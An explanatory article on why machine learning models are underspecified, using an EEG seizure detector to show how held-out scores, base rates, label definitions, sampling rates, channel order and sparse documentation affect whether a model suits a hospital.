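# Underspecified machine learning models: why matching input types and dimensions does not make a model suitable

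## What a model's interface states and what it leaves out

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. Developers collect inputs together with the answers they want, and a training program adjusts the function's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs come close to those answers. Other programs can then call the model much as they call any software component, by passing in an array of numbers and getting a prediction back. Before the call, a program can check that the array has the right data type and dimensions. These requirements make up the model's interface. The program usually cannot check whether the prediction for that particular array can be trusted, because nobody has written down, in a form a machine could test, the conditions under which the model works. Software engineers sometimes call such a model underspecified.

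In *MLGuard*, Wong, Barnett and colleagues (2023) use software that detects epileptic seizures to illustrate the problem. The software reads an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode's voltage, measured relative to a reference electrode, forms one channel. The recorder measures each channel a fixed number of times per second, called the sampling rate, and stores the measurements as a list of numbers. For the routine recordings used in *Normative characterization of age-related periodic and aperiodic activity*, a German university hospital placed 19 electrodes at standard positions on the head and sampled each at 256 hertz, or 256 times a second. Ten seconds of such a recording make a table of 19 rows and 2,560 columns. A seizure detector takes a table like this and labels it seizure or non-seizure.

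To build the detector, developers fit a model to most of a set of recordings that neurologists have already labelled. They then run a held-out test, which measures how often the model labels the remaining recordings correctly. Wong and colleagues argue that a detector with an excellent held-out score may still be wrong for a hospital, even if the hospital's recordings have exactly the type and dimensions that the detector accepts. Models, they write, "lack a full machine-checkable specification". The detector's developers may have used different electrode positions, a different sampling rate or a different filter (a step that removes unwanted frequencies from the signal), or they may have trained it on adults while the hospital treats children. The detector still returns a label. A false alarm can then lead to a wrong diagnosis, and with it to drug side effects, driving restrictions and lost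 job opportunities, while a missed seizure delays treatment and raises the risk of injury or death.

### What types and shapes exclude

The detector in the example is stored in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common file format for trained neural networks. Developers must give the names, types and shapes of the model's inputs and outputs. Each shape must specify the number of dimensions, but developers can leave their sizes open. They can put conditions of use in a free-text description or in an optional list of labelled entries, for which the standard defines only two labels, author and licence. A developer can add an entry for the sampling rate, but other programs are not required to check for it.

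Checks on type and shape catch real mistakes. They stop a program from passing text to a model that needs numbers, or a colour photograph, stored as a three-dimensional array, to a model that needs a two-dimensional table. If the developer has fixed the sizes, they also stop a recording with 21 channels from reaching a model built for 19. But they let through any input with the right type and shape, including random noise or a good recording with its channels in the wrong order.

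A less obvious problem is that checks on type and shape can miss a difference in sampling rate. *Sleep spindles across youth affected by schizophrenia or anti-N-methyl-D-aspartate-receptor encephalitis* pools recordings from several hospitals, including one in Zurich that sampled at 256 hertz and one in Datteln that sampled at 200. Only seven electrodes were common to all the patient groups. A detector that takes 2,560 samples from each of those seven would accept both ten seconds of brain activity from Zurich and 12.8 seconds from Datteln. If the detector had been trained on recordings at 256 hertz, an electrical discharge that repeats twice a second in a Datteln patient would have the same spacing, 100 samples, as one that repeats 2.56 times a second in the training data. Those two rates fall on opposite sides of 2.5 a second, one of the dividing lines neurologists use between seizure and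 non-seizure.

Some designers deliberately keep the interface this minimal. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which engineers state properties of neural networks for a program to prove or refute. A declaration in this language lists a name, a number type and a shape for each input and output, so many models can fit the same declaration and may have nothing else in common. To constrain behaviour, engineers have to add separate assertions, for instance that one output never exceeds another while the inputs stay within certain bounds. Keeping the declaration minimal is sensible engineering, since nobody has to rewrite the assertions when a colleague exports the model again with different internal names.

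Documentation can supply some of what the interface leaves out. Researchers have proposed standard templates such as model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe the data used to build it. Wong and colleagues object that someone has to read these documents, if they exist, and work out what they imply, and that a program cannot enforce them. They propose attaching contracts that a machine can check.

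### A tax return and a picture caption

Even diligent developers who try to write the missing specification often fail. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) explains why by comparing a program that computes taxes with one that writes captions for photographs.

A tax program follows a rule that exists before the program is written. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives a US example in which a single person pays 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on income above that, up to $47,150. The tax on $20,000 is therefore $1,160 plus $1,008, or $2,168. A faulty program that charges a flat 12% returns $2,400, and being close to the right amount doesn't make that correct. Nobody would accept a tax program that gave correct returns to only 98% of its users, because even one wrong output for a valid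 input counts as a bug.

No such rule exists for captions. Developers can collect thousands of photographs with good captions, and human judges can rate new captions, but the judges may disagree and none of them is applying a formula. Kästner and colleagues stress that developers use machine learning because they have no specification to program from and must rely on examples instead. There is therefore little reason to expect a specification to come with the finished model.

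The captioning system they discuss, which Besmira Nushi and colleagues had studied earlier, also shows that matching types helps little. It chains three components. A detector lists the objects in a photograph with a confidence score for each, a language model writes 500 candidate sentences from that list, and a ranker picks the sentence that best suits the picture. Each component's output has the type that the next one needs. Yet the system captioned a photograph with no blender in it "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the ranker had chosen that sentence. An engineer could find the faulty component in the tax program by checking each component's output against its rule, but the captioning components have no such rules. Repairing one part of a tax program can expose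 a bug elsewhere, but it should not make a correct return wrong. When the researchers corrected the detector's list by hand for another photograph, however, the caption got worse and mentioned a person who had not been in the list.

### Why nobody can write down the meaningful inputs

A specification of a component usually has two halves. The precondition, P, describes the inputs that a caller may supply, and the postcondition, Q, describes what the component then guarantees about its output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the claim that a verification program tries to prove about a network f as

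for every input x: if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

For some networks, engineers can specify both a condition on the inputs and what the output must be when it holds. The oldest test case in the field is a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. It takes five measurements, such as the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and picks one of five pieces of advice for the pilot. Its engineers wrote nine properties, one of which requires that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not report that the way is clear. They could write this property because every input is a named physical quantity, so "directly ahead" can be defined as a range of angles.

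The inputs to an image model are pixel values, with no names for the things they depict. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few of these grids make sense, and nobody can describe which ones. To state formally that a self-driving car must detect every pedestrian, an engineer would need to describe the set of all images that contain pedestrians, in any weather and from any camera angle. The paper's formula for this requirement has a question mark in place of the set of inputs and another in the property. A method that could reliably locate the pedestrians in any image would already solve the problem the network is meant to solve. Bollig (2026) makes the same point about telling dogs from cats in *Verification of Neural Networks*, noting that if we could write the rule down, we probably would not need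 the network.

Even for EEG, where neurologists have a written definition of a seizure, applying the definition takes expert judgment, and experts differ. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's 2021 terminology, which *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring* summarises, defines an electrographic seizure as either epileptiform discharges that average more than 2.5 per second for at least ten seconds, or any pattern with "definite evolution" that lasts at least ten seconds. A program can measure the duration, but deciding whether a discharge is epileptiform or an evolution is definite takes training. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, reviewers sorted 604 recordings into categories that ranged from prolonged seizure activity to no abnormality. Five reviewers who had seen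 all the files agreed 70.5% of the time, and that figure covers only recordings with a majority label. Another 29 recordings had no clear majority.

The number in the definition is also in dispute. According to *Rethinking the electrographical boundaries of status epilepticus*, researchers validated the criteria on groups in which 38% and 52% of the patients already had epilepsy. Among critically ill patients with rhythmic or periodic EEG patterns, only 3% to 23% have a history of epilepsy, and in those patients discharges at 1.5 a second or slower are still associated with a high probability of seizures and with damage to neurons. So even the human rule seems to work well for one population and to be doubtful for others, and its text doesn't specify these populations.

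One partial way around the obstacle is to specify a weaker property, usually robustness, that needs no definition of a dog or a seizure. A network f is robust around a known input x₀ if every input within a small distance ε of x₀ produces an output within a small distance δ of f(x₀). Cordeiro and colleagues explain that verifiers commonly use small regions around the training examples in place of the set of realistic inputs, because that set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Robustness is useful but falls far short of correctness, since a detector that answers "non-seizure" to every input is perfectly robust.

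Girard-Satabin and colleagues instead use a simulator, a program that draws street scenes from settings such as the number and positions of pedestrians. Because the settings record where the pedestrians are, an engineer can require the network to behave correctly for every possible setting. The resulting proof covers pedestrians as the simulator draws them. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest specifying the whole system instead of the component. They argue that it may be hopeless to define a pedestrian, but it should be straightforward to require that the car keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This is a strong reply for cars, but it helps much less with the hospital, because the whole system is required to alert the staff when a patient has a seizure, and that requirement still depends on a definition of "seizure".

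### What a held-out score guarantees

In place of a specification, a model normally comes with a held-out score, and it is worth being exact about what this number promises. Let P now stand for the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training examples came. Let ℓ be a loss, a penalty for the difference between a prediction and the true label. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

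R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average penalty over random pairs of an input X and a label Y drawn from P. The held-out test estimates this average on fresh examples from the same distribution. D'Amour and colleagues describe the result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data drawn from P. If the test set is large, that is a real guarantee, and a useful one. It is also a narrow guarantee, because it concerns an average and because it concerns P.

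A hypothetical example shows both limits. Suppose that 90% of the recordings used to train and test a detector come from adults and 10% from children, and that the detector is right on 98% of the adult recordings and 68% of the children's. Its held-out accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, a figure that doesn't show how much worse it does on children. If a children's hospital installs the detector, and its patients resemble the children in the training data, the accuracy there will be about 68%. The model is the same and the original test was correct, but the hospital's recordings come from a different distribution, which the contract doesn't cover.

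Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, trace the weakness to how developers get their test data. They usually split one body of data into training and test sets, so the two resemble each other. Developers either don't know how these sets relate to the data the model will receive in operation or assume, without saying so, that they are similar. The researchers propose treating the test data as the requirement and specifying it before training starts. For a camera in a car, they sketch a test set with 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, with a required performance for each, such as recognising 90% of pedestrians on fine days and 85% on fine nights. A hospital could set similar proportions and requirements by age group and ward. This statistical specification would be much better than a single average, although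 it still would not determine which label is right for the next patient's recording.

### Ordinary software has weak specifications too

The comparison with taxes makes ordinary software look better specified than it usually is, as Kästner and colleagues admit. Programmers almost never see the complete formal specifications described in textbooks. They work from informal descriptions that cover part of a component's behaviour and omit its side effects, or they have no written description at all. This leads to the objection that machine learning models are not special, and that engineers already know how to work with incomplete specifications.

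The tax program supports the objection. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues report that its testers face an "oracle problem" because somebody may have to interpret the statutes to know the correct output for a given taxpayer. Testers therefore compare taxpayers instead. A blind person must not owe more than an otherwise identical sighted person, and somebody with a higher income must not owe less. The flat 12% program passes the income test. The ONNX format is another example. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation covered convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence, roughly that the operation takes an array and a filter and computes the output. For details of other operations, it referred readers to the manuals of other software.

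Kästner and colleagues answer that engineers can still, in principle, provide a specification on demand. Convolution has an exact mathematical definition that someone can write out when it matters. Since 2024, a working group has been preparing a precise account of part of ONNX for safety-related uses, though Roy and colleagues note that it had announced no release date as of 2026. When a tax statute is ambiguous, a court or the tax authority can decide what it means, and a programmer can then turn the decision into code. Neurologists who are asked for the missing rule about seizures will provide the criteria, which include "definite evolution."

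This reply seems right, but it depends heavily on the words "in principle". No one has a complete specification of a large tax program either, and for some conventional systems no one could produce one. Kästner and colleagues mention home automation, where a heater, a fan and a window controller affect each other through the air in the room. Models can also have partial specifications, such as a fairness requirement. Kästner and colleagues therefore don't put conventional software and models at opposite ends of a scale. The two still differ in what counts as failure. A single wrong output from a conventional component is a bug, whereas users of a model expect some wrong outputs. They may be happy with 30% correct answers on a very hard problem and unimpressed by 99% on another, so they judge whether the model fits their purpose well enough. That judgement depends on what the model is for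 and where it will be used, which the interface doesn't specify.

### Three uses of the word "underspecified"

Researchers use "underspecified" for different things. Wong and colleagues apply it to a model whose behaviour is unclear when the incoming data change in subtle ways, and they criticise interfaces that omit the conditions of use. They cite D'Amour and colleagues for the term, but that paper applies it to the training pipeline, the whole procedure that produces and validates a model. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores, which may then behave differently in other settings. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, use the word for written instructions to a language model that leave out essential requirements, such as a developer's prompt for a travel adviser that never mentions visas.

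The citation in *MLGuard* is understandable, since an interface can hardly list behaviour that the developers do not know about, but the two problems call for different work. A developer who knows that all the training recordings ran at 256 hertz can quickly fix the interface by writing the number down and adding a check. If the same developer trains the detector twice, from different random starting values, the two models may get the same held-out score even though one does badly on children. The developer will not learn this from the score, and cannot document it until somebody tests both models on recordings from children. A hospital that asks the supplier only for fuller documentation may get the sampling rate and electrode positions and still not know whether it has bought the model that does badly on children.

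## Compare the prediction task with the application's needs

A hospital can start judging a seizure detector without running it. It first writes down what the model must predict, for which patients, from what information, and when, along with the consequences of each kind of mistake. It then compares each entry with what the developers assumed. The table does this for an imaginary children's intensive care unit and an imaginary detector whose interface matches the unit's recordings exactly.

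| | What the unit needs | What the developers assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Whether this child is having a seizure that needs treatment | Whether a neurologist would mark a ten-second window as seizure |
| Patients | Critically ill children | Adults who came for a routine recording |
| Information | The EEG up to the present moment | The whole recording, including what follows the window |
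| Moment | Within a minute of onset | After the recording has ended |
| Cost of error | A missed seizure is far worse than a false alarm | Both mistakes count the same |

Some of these differences matter more than others. The unit can account for the harm from missed events and false alarms by changing the score at which the detector raises an alarm. But changing that score doesn't help if the detector needs the end of the recording, because a nurse has to act before then. The unit can reject such a detector immediately.

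Developers would benefit from writing the same list before they collect any data. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, argue that unintended behaviour often breaks a requirement that people could have stated at the start. They trained models on UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within each period from one to ten years. The ten-year risk can't be lower than the five-year risk, yet the neural networks broke this rule at least once for over 99% of patients. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, broke it for about 20%. The models were trained to answer ten separate yes-or-no questions, but a doctor needs a single risk curve that is consistent over time. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the model with the worst score at five years broke the rule least often.

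Writing down the task can also show that a model lacks an input it needs. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, worked with two Siemens engineers on a device that detects cooling faults in electric motors. An early version relied on vibration. The engineers listed what they knew about the motor, for instance that a broken fan makes it vibrate and reduces airflow, and that the surrounding air temperature affects a sensor mounted on the outside. The group drew these facts as a graph of causes and effects. From it they concluded that the device needed a second sensor for the surrounding temperature and that the training data had to include motors that vibrate although their cooling works. The exercise took only three workshops, but Heyn and colleagues leave open how much such requirements improve the finished model.

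### Who defined the labels

A model learns to reproduce its labels, so a buyer needs to know what the labels record. "Seizure" might mean that an expert saw one in the EEG, that the patient visibly convulsed, or that a doctor gave treatment. Developers who follow the ten-second criterion for electrographic seizures will label an eight-second discharge "non-seizure". If an intensive care unit wants alerts for these brief discharges, the detector will be unsuitable because it was trained not to flag them, and the held-out test will have counted each one it didn't flag as correct.

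It also matters who applied the definition. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviews 61 papers on models that diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 32 papers that used private data, 23 took the diagnosis from a laboratory test. Some of the others took it from the same images that the model would read, which inflates the model's measured accuracy because agreeing with whoever read the image counts as a correct diagnosis. Public collections were used in 32 papers, including three that also used private data. Anybody could upload images to many of these collections, so the researchers could not confirm that the patients had COVID-19.

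This circularity is hard to avoid with seizures because experts define an electrographic seizure by how the EEG looks. The buyer should at least ask how many experts read each recording and what the developers did when they disagreed. If the developers dropped the disputed windows, the held-out score covers only the easier cases, but the model will also have to classify the harder ones on the ward.

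### How common the target is

Two numbers describe a detector's mistakes better than accuracy does. Sensitivity is the share of seizure windows that set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of non-seizure windows that do not. Suppose both are 95%. What a nurse wants to know is different: when the alarm sounds, how likely is a seizure? The answer depends on the base rate, the share of all windows that contain a seizure. Writing π for the base rate,

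share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

Developers often balance their data so that half the windows contain seizures, which makes π 0.5 and 95% of alarms true. On a ward where one window in a thousand contains a seizure, 100,000 windows include 100 with seizures, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms among the other 99,900 windows, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are true.

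The detector's accuracy is 95% in both settings, so accuracy does not reflect the change. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate on the ward. Each bed produces 8,640 ten-second windows a day and about 430 false alarms, or roughly one every three minutes. The specificity would have to be about 99.9% for half the alarms to be true at this base rate and sensitivity.

Whether 1.9% is acceptable depends on the hospital's written estimates of how bad each kind of error is. Each true alarm comes with about 53 false ones, so answering them all makes sense only if missing a seizure is at least 53 times as bad as making an unnecessary trip to the bedside. That may well be true of a seizure that could injure a child's brain. But the benefit depends on nurses continuing to respond, and they will probably stop if they hear an alarm every three minutes. Giunchiglia and colleagues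 list this "alarm fatigue" as one reason for hospitals to control false positives.

Many models output a probability instead of a bare label, and a hospital can correct it for a new base rate. Let p stand for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities on the ward. For an input x and a class y (here seizure or non-seizure), *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the corrected probability from Bayes' theorem:

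q(y | x) = w(y) p(y | x) / Σₖ w(k) p(k | x), where w(y) = q(y) / p(y).

The weight w(y) is the ratio of the new base rate to the old one, and dividing by the sum over all classes k makes the corrected probabilities add up to one. Suppose the detector, trained on balanced data, gives a window a 95% probability of seizure. The seizure term is (0.001 / 0.5) × 0.95 = 0.0019, and the non-seizure term is (0.999 / 0.5) × 0.05 = 0.0999. The corrected probability is 0.0019 / 0.1018, again about 1.9%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) has a two-class version that amounts to multiplying odds, which is easier by hand. Multiplying the detector's odds of 19 to 1 by the ward's odds of 1 to 999 gives 19 to 999. The corrected probability would reach one half only if the detector's output reached 99.9%.

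The formula holds only under a condition stated in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025): for each class y and every set M of possible inputs, the probability that an input of class y falls in M must be the same in the old data and the new. Seizures may be rarer on the ward, but the ward's seizures and non-seizure windows must each look like their counterparts in the training data. For non-seizure windows, this is doubtful in intensive care. If the training data contrasted seizures with the quiet EEGs of outpatients, they contained few of the rhythmic patterns that critically ill patients produce without a definite seizure. The detector may then give far more false alarms than expected from its specificity, and adjusting for the base rate will not correct for them.

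A hospital can detect such a failure by measuring the detector's AUC on its own labelled recordings. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random seizure window above a random non-seizure window, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the condition, the AUC must stay the same. A clearly different AUC therefore shows that the condition is false, though an unchanged one doesn't prove that it is true.

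The hospital also needs the new base rate, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes ways to estimate it. The detector's original outputs must also be real probabilities, meaning that on data like its training data, about 95% of the windows it scores at 95% contain seizures. Developers often don't report whether a model's outputs are real probabilities. Roberts and colleagues found that four of the 24 COVID-19 papers that used older machine learning methods reported this.

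Even when every condition holds, the correction doesn't change how the windows rank from most to least likely to contain a seizure. It helps the nurse judge how far to trust an alarm, but it cannot make the detector better at separating seizures from everything else. The hospital can only choose a threshold that trades missed seizures against false alarms. The papers gave little help with this choice either, since only one of those that measured sensitivity and specificity on a single test set reported its threshold.

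### Whether examples are independent and the relation lasts

Thousands of EEG windows can come from one patient, with the same skull, illness and loose electrode. This violates the usual assumption behind a held-out score, that each example is drawn independently. If developers shuffle all the windows before splitting them, nearly every patient ends up in both the training set and the test set. The score then measures how well the detector works on patients in its training data, but the hospital will use it on new patients. Roberts and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say how they kept each patient's images on one side of the split.

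People can easily make the same error with public data without noticing. People combine existing collections and redistribute them under new names, so two apparently separate datasets may share images. One COVID-19 paper reported a test on outside data, but that dataset contained both of the datasets used for training.

Dependence between windows from the same patient also affects how to interpret an error rate on the ward. A 5% false alarm rate could come from occasional false alarms for every patient, or from one patient in twenty whose EEG sets off the alarm all day, and these would affect staff differently. A buyer should ask for results per patient, and for the number of patients as well as windows, since 10,000 windows from 20 people are much weaker evidence than 10,000 independent windows.

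Developers also assume that the relation between input and label will stay the same. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* lists new scanning equipment, new scanning protocols and unexpected changes in local disease prevalence among the things that can degrade a medical model over time. A change in the definition of a label is harder to notice because the inputs look the same as before. If neurologists agree on a new criterion for seizures, a detector trained on the old labels will keep applying the old one. Comparing the inputs statistically can reveal a new amplifier but not a new criterion, so the hospital needs to know when the labels were made and which version of the criteria they follow.

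### When the best model for the data is wrong for the job

An input can also be present in training but missing in use. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) studied a neural network for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer. The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe. Doctors often mark the skin beside a suspicious lesion with violet surgical ink, which appears in the photograph. According to D'Amour and colleagues, the network relied strongly on this ink.

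A model has to use the ink to predict best on the held-out test, because the ink carries information that the picture of the lesion lacks. The doctor who marked the lesion may have felt it or asked the patient about its history. But a clinic needs the network's prediction while the doctor is still deciding, when there may be no ink, or when ink reflects only a routine precaution. D'Amour and colleagues call a failure structural when the best model for the training distribution is wrong for the application. Training again from other random starting values does not help, and neither does collecting more photographs in the same way, because the network would still learn to use the ink.

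A seizure detector could have the same problem. Suppose many recordings labelled "seizure" include the minutes after a doctor gave a benzodiazepine, a drug that stops seizures and adds fast activity to the EEG. The model could learn to detect the drug's effect instead of the seizure. It would score extremely well on held-out data, but on the ward it would raise the alarm just after the patient had been treated.

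The choice of comparison group can create a structural mismatch even when every input remains available, as in the COVID-19 detectors. Roberts and colleagues found that 16 of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five. In the image database that *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* discusses, both the "Normal" and the "Viral Pneumonia" images came from that source. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. Because an X-ray shows whether a patient is a young child much more clearly than it shows signs of COVID-19, which are often ambiguous, the best model for these data will use age. In a clinic where adults arrive both with and without COVID-19, age is almost no help in identifying who has it, and a model that had learned only to tell adults from children would classify every adult as infected.

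Roberts and colleagues infer this from the make-up of the data and did not examine each model to confirm it. They do cite an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which dataset an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and almost 1, and could predict COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. It must have been using information from outside the lungs.

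A mismatch like this can be repaired by changing either the task or the data, and *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* reports trying both. It describes dropping the COVID-19 cases and predicting only whether a child had viral pneumonia and, separately, assembling a new dataset without the age difference. A hospital with a finished model can usually change only the task. It can use the model for the narrower job that the training data support, if it needs that job done, or look for another model.

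### What developers disclose

Someone has to fill in the right-hand column of the table, but the people who know the entries often don't pass them on. For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) interviewed 20 practitioners about projects that had gone wrong because one group made a false assumption about another's work. They collected 140 such cases and traced them to 232 pieces of information that nobody had communicated. Of these, 36% concerned the trained model, 16% the computing environment it ran in, 15% its task and purpose, and 10% the raw data.

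Software engineers and data scientists each lacked information from the other. Software engineers lacked information about models. Specifications and test cases each accounted for 17% of these gaps, and a model's assumptions and limits accounted for another 14%. Data scientists lacked information about the model's task and purpose, where 29% of the gaps concerned business goals and 26% concerned the criteria for success. One data scientist described the typical assignment as "Go do some data science to it." Data scientists also lacked statistics about the data the model would receive in operation, which made up 37% of the gaps about operational data, so they could not check whether their training data were appropriate.

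These are shares of missing pieces of information, not of people, and the researchers interviewed their own contacts. In a follow-up survey with 31 replies, all 16 data scientists and eight of the ten software engineers said it was important to share a model's evaluation results. All ten engineers and 15 of the 16 data scientists said the same about its assumptions and limits. Lewis and colleagues interpret such differences as a sign that the professions have different priorities, but only two engineers account for the first difference and one data scientist for the second. The survey is better evidence that nearly everyone wants the information.

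Model cards and datasheets are supposed to supply this information. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a model card should give the model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. A data card, which is similar to a datasheet, should cover where the data came from, how people collected them and whom they represent. With complete documents of both kinds, a hospital could answer most of its questions, though perhaps not how the developers handled disagreement over labels.

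Few models are fully documented. In March 2025, over 31% of the models on Hugging Face, a public model library, had no model card, according to *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025). Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to extract documentation for 97,940 models from the same library, each with more than 100 downloads, in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. The program found a named dataset for 39% of them, technical limitations for 17%, and an intended use for none.

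The zero may be an undercount. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found that roughly 60% mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable. They also counted 97 different section names for usage information, so a program that looks for one standard field could easily miss it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of their tool may affect which fields appear. Both studies still indicate that developers tend to document what they built more fully than where it will fail. More than 90% of the cards that Mamirov and colleagues read described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics.

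Public information about medical devices is also thin. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 1995 and 2023. Summaries gave the study's sample size for 46.7% of them, the study sites for 18.4% and the participants' demographics for 4.5%. For the 168 devices authorised in 2024, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries reported race or ethnicity, and that complete figures for sensitivity and specificity were disclosed for fewer than a fifth of devices. A hospital needs both figures to do the base-rate calculation. It should ask the manufacturer for any missing information, since manufacturers may know more than they publish.

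In the European Union, part of this comparison will become a legal duty. Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Annex IV requires technical documentation of where the data came from and how the developers labelled them. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date would normally apply to a seizure detector sold as a medical device.

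The developers' duty covers only the purpose they state. If they train a detector on adults and sell it for use on adults, their data may satisfy Article 10, but that won't protect a children's ward that installs it anyway.

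## Check what the input numbers mean

Once a hospital has found a detector built for the right task, it has to check what the detector's input numbers stand for. A neural network turns one list of real numbers into another. The hospital has a recording of a child's brain and wants to know whether to send a nurse, so somebody must write code to convert in both directions. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the complete solution as three functions applied in turn,

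u(f(e(p))),

where p is the object in the application, e encodes it as numbers, f is the network, and u decodes the network's output into an answer. In a seizure detector, e might select 19 channels, filter them and divide every voltage by a constant, and u might raise an alarm when the output exceeds 0.8. The developers trained f on inputs from one particular e. If the hospital writes its own e and it differs, the held-out score no longer describes the system on the ward.

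Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between meaningful objects and vectors of real numbers the "embedding gap". In their smallest example, a program encodes an input's two possible values, Yes and No, as 0.0 and 1.0. The network will also return an output for 0.97, which means neither Yes nor No.

Model files often contain only f. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021), which drew on conversations with engineers who put models on phones, reports that these engineers usually have to write their own version of the encoding step, with no easy way to check it against the one used in training. Asking the model's author may not help, because training software often converts the numbers internally and the author may not know this.

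### One array, two recordings

As with the Zurich and Datteln recordings, tables of the same size can cover different lengths of time. A table of 19 channels by 1,024 samples holds four seconds of brain activity sampled at 256 hertz, but only two seconds at 512. Both rates occur in the four public seizure datasets that *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) compares. The CHB-MIT recordings are sampled at 256 hertz and the Siena recordings at 512.

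If a program reads a recording sampled at 512 hertz as though it were sampled at 256, it doubles the time between samples, so every rhythm appears at half its true frequency and every event appears to last twice as long. A 10 hertz rhythm would appear at 5 hertz. In an adult, 10 hertz over the back of the head is typical of relaxed wakefulness, whereas 5 hertz suggests drowsiness or, in somebody who is awake, a possible abnormality. A six-second run of discharges would appear to last twelve seconds and exceed the ten-second minimum for a seizure.

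The remedy is to resample the recording. To go from 512 to 256 hertz, a program should first filter out everything above 128 hertz and then keep every second sample. Without the filter, muscle activity at 200 hertz would appear at 56 hertz, even if the original recording had nothing at that frequency. Smaller differences in sampling rate probably matter much less. For example, the SeizeIT1 dataset is sampled at 250 hertz, and reading it as 256 would shift a 10 hertz rhythm only to 10.24 hertz.

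The order of the rows matters too. SzCORE lists the left side of the head first, then the midline, then the right, so its first rows are Fp1, F3, C3 and P3. The letters give the region of the head, and odd numbers are on the left. Many recorders alternate sides instead, starting with Fp1, Fp2, F3 and F4. If a detector trained on SzCORE's order received data in this order, the fourth row would contain a right frontal electrode instead of a left parietal one, and a seizure confined to the left side would be spread across the table.

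The values in each row also depend on the reference. Suppose a discharge of 190 microvolts reaches one electrode and no other. That channel reads 190 microvolts against a distant, quiet reference, and the other 18 read zero. Many laboratories use a common average reference, subtracting the mean of all 19 electrodes from each. The active channel then reads 180 microvolts and each of the others reads −10. A program can easily convert the first set of values into the second, but some recordings can't be converted. CHB-MIT supplies only bipolar channels, each the difference between two electrodes on the head, and Dan and colleagues found no way to convert these to the average-reference format.

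Filters and units are just as easy to get wrong. A hospital in Europe may filter out electrical interference from the mains at 50 hertz, and one in the United States at 60. Some software stores EEG in microvolts and some in volts, which differ by a factor of a million. If a network trained on microvolts is given a recording in volts, its input is practically a flat line. The mistake does no harm if the network first divides each channel by its standard deviation, because the units cancel, but then the network can't use the absolute size of a wave.

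### Measured losses in image models

Researchers have measured the effects of such faults most clearly in image models. A colour photograph has three channels, and some published models need them in the order red, green, blue while others need blue, green, red. *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) gives the usual scaling step as (x − μ)/σ, where x is a pixel value from 0 to 255 and the constants μ and σ vary from model to model. A program also has to shrink the photograph to the model's input size, and it can calculate the new pixels in many ways.

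Qiu and colleagues ran several image classifiers on phones and introduced one fault at a time. None of the faults caused an error message.

| Fault | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Colour channels in the wrong order | 7–19% |
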